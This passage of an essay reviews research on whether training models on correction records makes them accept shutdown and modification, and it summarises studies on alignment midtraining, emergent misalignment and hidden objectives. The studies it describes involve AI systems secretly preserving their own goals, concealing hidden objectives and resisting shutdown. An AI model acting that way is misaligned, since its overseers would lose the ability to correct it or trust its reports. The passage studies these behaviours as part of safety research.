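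The hardest objection is that a model may not accept corrections it finds unconvincing. Open-mindedness, as defined here, means changing a view when the reasons warrant it. Researchers train models to resist unsupported assertions in order to reduce sycophancy. A shutdown order with no explanation resembles such an assertion, so a model trained this way might also resist legitimate orders.

The reply is again to separate belief from action, and also to attend to who is speaking. Suppose that a museum uses a model to maintain its web page about the Harrow Point light:

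| What happens | What the model should believe | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor insists, without evidence, on 1868 | The light opened in 1871 | Keep the date |
| A visitor supplies an official notice of the first lighting, dated March 1870 | The light opened in 1870 | Change the date |
| The museum's director tells it to stop editing and gives no reason | The light opened in 1871 | Stop |
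| A visitor argues persuasively that the director is wrong to stop it | The director may be wrong | Stay stopped and pass on the argument |

Page histories contain plenty of examples like the cases about dates, but fewer like the director's order. Some human records show a person complying while still disagreeing, such as a programmer who writes "I still prefer my version, but it's your project" and makes the change. These would be especially useful because they teach a model to defer without pretending to agree.

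Even so, nobody should want a model that defers to everyone on everything. In another of Potham and Harms's stories, an agent refuses a person's order to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the refusal counts as a failure of corrigibility. They also recommend technical limits on harmful actions whatever the person commands, which is hard to reconcile with unconditional deference. The narrower aim of accepting shutdown and modification, but not every instruction, avoids much of this problem.

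### Whether documents can shape dispositions

The argument for transfer requires that documents have a lasting effect on how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens. The models differed in the text about AI in their training data. For two of them, about 1% of the training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI system faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either well or badly.

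The test asked each model to choose between two actions. One question, for example, was whether to design a successor that followed its developers' goals or one that secretly preserved the model's own. Guessing would give the misaligned answer 50% of the time. The researchers wrote documents about the situations in one set of questions but not in the other:

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, situations in the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
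|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training. With a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training worked almost as well as including them throughout. Without that prompt, the misaligned rates were 15.2% for the late addition and 13.2% for the full run. Training on the documents lowered average performance on general tests by 2 to 4 points.

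Many of the documents about aligned AI describe a system that considers a harmful action before rejecting it, so they somewhat resemble revision records. But unlike a page history about a lighthouse, they are explicitly about AI and describe the kinds of choices in the test.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reused the documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then used reinforcement learning to train all three to reason about subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training. On questions like those in the original study, the copies still differed in the expected direction, but by less. In realistic conversations, the two trained on documents about AI scored about the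 same as each other on most tests, and as well as or better than the third. In agentic tasks, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly.

Surprisingly, documents about misbehaving AI could help as much as documents about well-behaved AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may have made alignment a more prominent idea for the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily. If so, a document's subject could matter more than the example it sets. That would make page histories less promising, because they would have to teach acceptance of correction by example alone.

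In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues examined what happens when later training pushes in the opposite direction. They invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about one motive or the other, then taught it the task with 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

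The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first figure fell from 90% to 13% and the second from 92% to 46%. Yet the model that now mostly failed to follow the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. Asking a model whether it accepts correction could miss a similar change.

Rules that appeared only in the documents also had limited influence. When the later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. Removing worked examples of those two rules from the documents reduced the gains. In a separate model, midtraining made the charter's choice 34 points more common after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points more common after reinforcement learning without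 written reasoning.

These studies conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues' post-training dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and largely did not cover the choices being tested. Baines and colleagues added examples that directly contradicted the documents. OpenAI used far more demanding reinforcement learning and found that the documents' effect faded most in the tests least like them. Together, the studies suggest that documents can set a model's default behaviour, but that later training can easily override it. This matters for corrigibility because training usually rewards agents for finishing tasks, and an agent that accepts a shutdown leaves its task unfinished.

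A default can also fade even when nothing contradicts it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a score of 77% on a test of compassion after training on documents, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated training examples. That experiment used a small model and light fine-tuning, so the advantage may have been unusually fragile.

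Other studies reach different conclusions about how early the documents need to appear. Minder and colleagues added short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of their pretraining documents. One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, while another trained on the same comments only near the end. On moral dilemmas outside the training data, the early version did better by about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 19 points in one with 3 billion that had also trained on five times as much text. The late version was at least as good at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. Tice and colleagues found that late training generally worked almost as well, but most of their tests were closer to the documents. Neither result establishes when to introduce revision records, but error correction in arithmetic is difficult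 to add late, which is some reason to start early.

The model that wrote the comments in Minder and colleagues' study was given only the text before each one, so it could not tailor them to what came next. A developer could add comments to page histories in the same way, placing them after an editor's objection and before the correction, which would avoid much of the hindsight in invented trains of thought. In the study, however, the benefits shrank when post-training used ordinary answers that didn't match the character in the comments.

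Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand. But the method failed in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), which used about 56,000 documents to present cheating on training tasks as compatible with being a good assistant. The documents were meant to stop such cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour.

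### First-person reactions and corrected examples

Two other results are closer to revision records, because they concern how people react to events and what happens when someone fixes a bad example. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* tested whether a model can pick up an attitude that its training text never states. The researchers trained ten models on a few hundred brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from someone with one of six beliefs about themselves, such as being capable or incapable. The models were then given new situations and chose among six replies, each matching one of the beliefs. They picked the reply that matched the trained belief 17% of the time before training and 31–41% afterwards, including on questions about memory, coping and the causes of events.

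This supports the idea that many small reactions to correction could teach a general attitude towards correction. The effect was weaker when the text belonged to somebody else, as it does in a page history. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a person called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a worksheet. Mixing in reactions from a second belief also weakened the effect, and real editors hold many different attitudes.

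Training on thousands of admissions of error might also teach a model that it is generally unreliable. After training on the reactions of someone who felt incapable, models often replied "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer correctly, at roughly three to six times the rate of models trained on the opposite belief. A model that learned it was unreliable could defer to everyone, which would look like corrigibility when the person was entitled to give it orders and like sycophancy otherwise.

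Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful example starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of harmless conversations. Some versions of the data left out a share of the bad examples, and others replaced the bad answers with correct ones. The table shows the share of coherent answers to unrelated questions that a judge model found misaligned:

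| Share of bad examples changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting the examples worked much better than deleting them, and the content of the corrections seemed to matter. Rewording a tenth of the bad answers while keeping the bad advice didn't clearly help. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples and adding the same number of good answers to new medical questions gave 23.1%, so some of the improvement probably came from good medical advice in general.

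In the corrected examples used to train Epifano's model, the good answer replaced the bad one, so this result is not evidence for revision records. A revision record would keep the bad answer, then show an objection and the corrected answer. Adding that version to the experiment, with a loss mask on the bad answer, would test whether showing the model the error and the correction together helps more than showing it the right answer alone.

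### The nearest tests of corrigibility

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether training on correction records makes a model more willing to accept shutdown or a change of goal. The closest experiment is in *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), which trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors using 385 school-level questions, each with one true and one false answer. In every training example, the assistant gave one of the answers, the user asked whether it was true, and the assistant replied honestly. The model was trained on both replies, so it also learned to make some of the mistakes.

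They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective and told it to keep that objective secret. For example, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while using only one expensive airline. When they later asked whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The trained model almost always admitted it, and seldom claimed to have one when it didn't. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines both kinds of accuracy, while the original model scored 0. The trained model also revealed 28–100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

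This is a striking amount of transfer from trivia questions, and it extends to one of Soares and colleagues' conditions, that the system not deceive its programmers. The trained model had learned to admit what it was doing when asked, but it pursued its hidden objectives about as successfully as before. The test had also instructed the model to keep a secret, so becoming more open with its questioner meant disobeying that earlier instruction. Li and colleagues did not ask it to stop or to accept a new goal.

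Jagadeesh and colleagues trained and tested corrigibility directly. Their fifteen traits include it and truthfulness, which covers withdrawing a false claim. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the model was rewarded for showing these traits, and scores rose on all seven of the traits they tested, including corrigibility. The model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. When they used the same conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness, they found no significant gains on a smaller set of tests, so practising on the situations was not enough by itself. Because they trained truthfulness and corrigibility together, the result can't show whether one leads to the other. But they generated each conversation for a particular trait, so they could train a model only on truthfulness and see whether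 its corrigibility score still rises.

A test of revision records could compare two models that differ only in whether they were trained on page histories or on final pages. Halfway through a long task, each would receive an order to stop or to pursue a different goal. The order would come from someone entitled to give it or from a stranger, with a good reason, a bad one or none. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, might supply the tasks. If the model trained on histories obeyed more of the legitimate orders given without a reason than the other model did, and no more of the stranger's, its readiness to revise would have carried over to corrigibility. If it obeyed more often only when the reasons were good, training would have made it more open-minded, but it would still put its own judgement above its overseers' authority.
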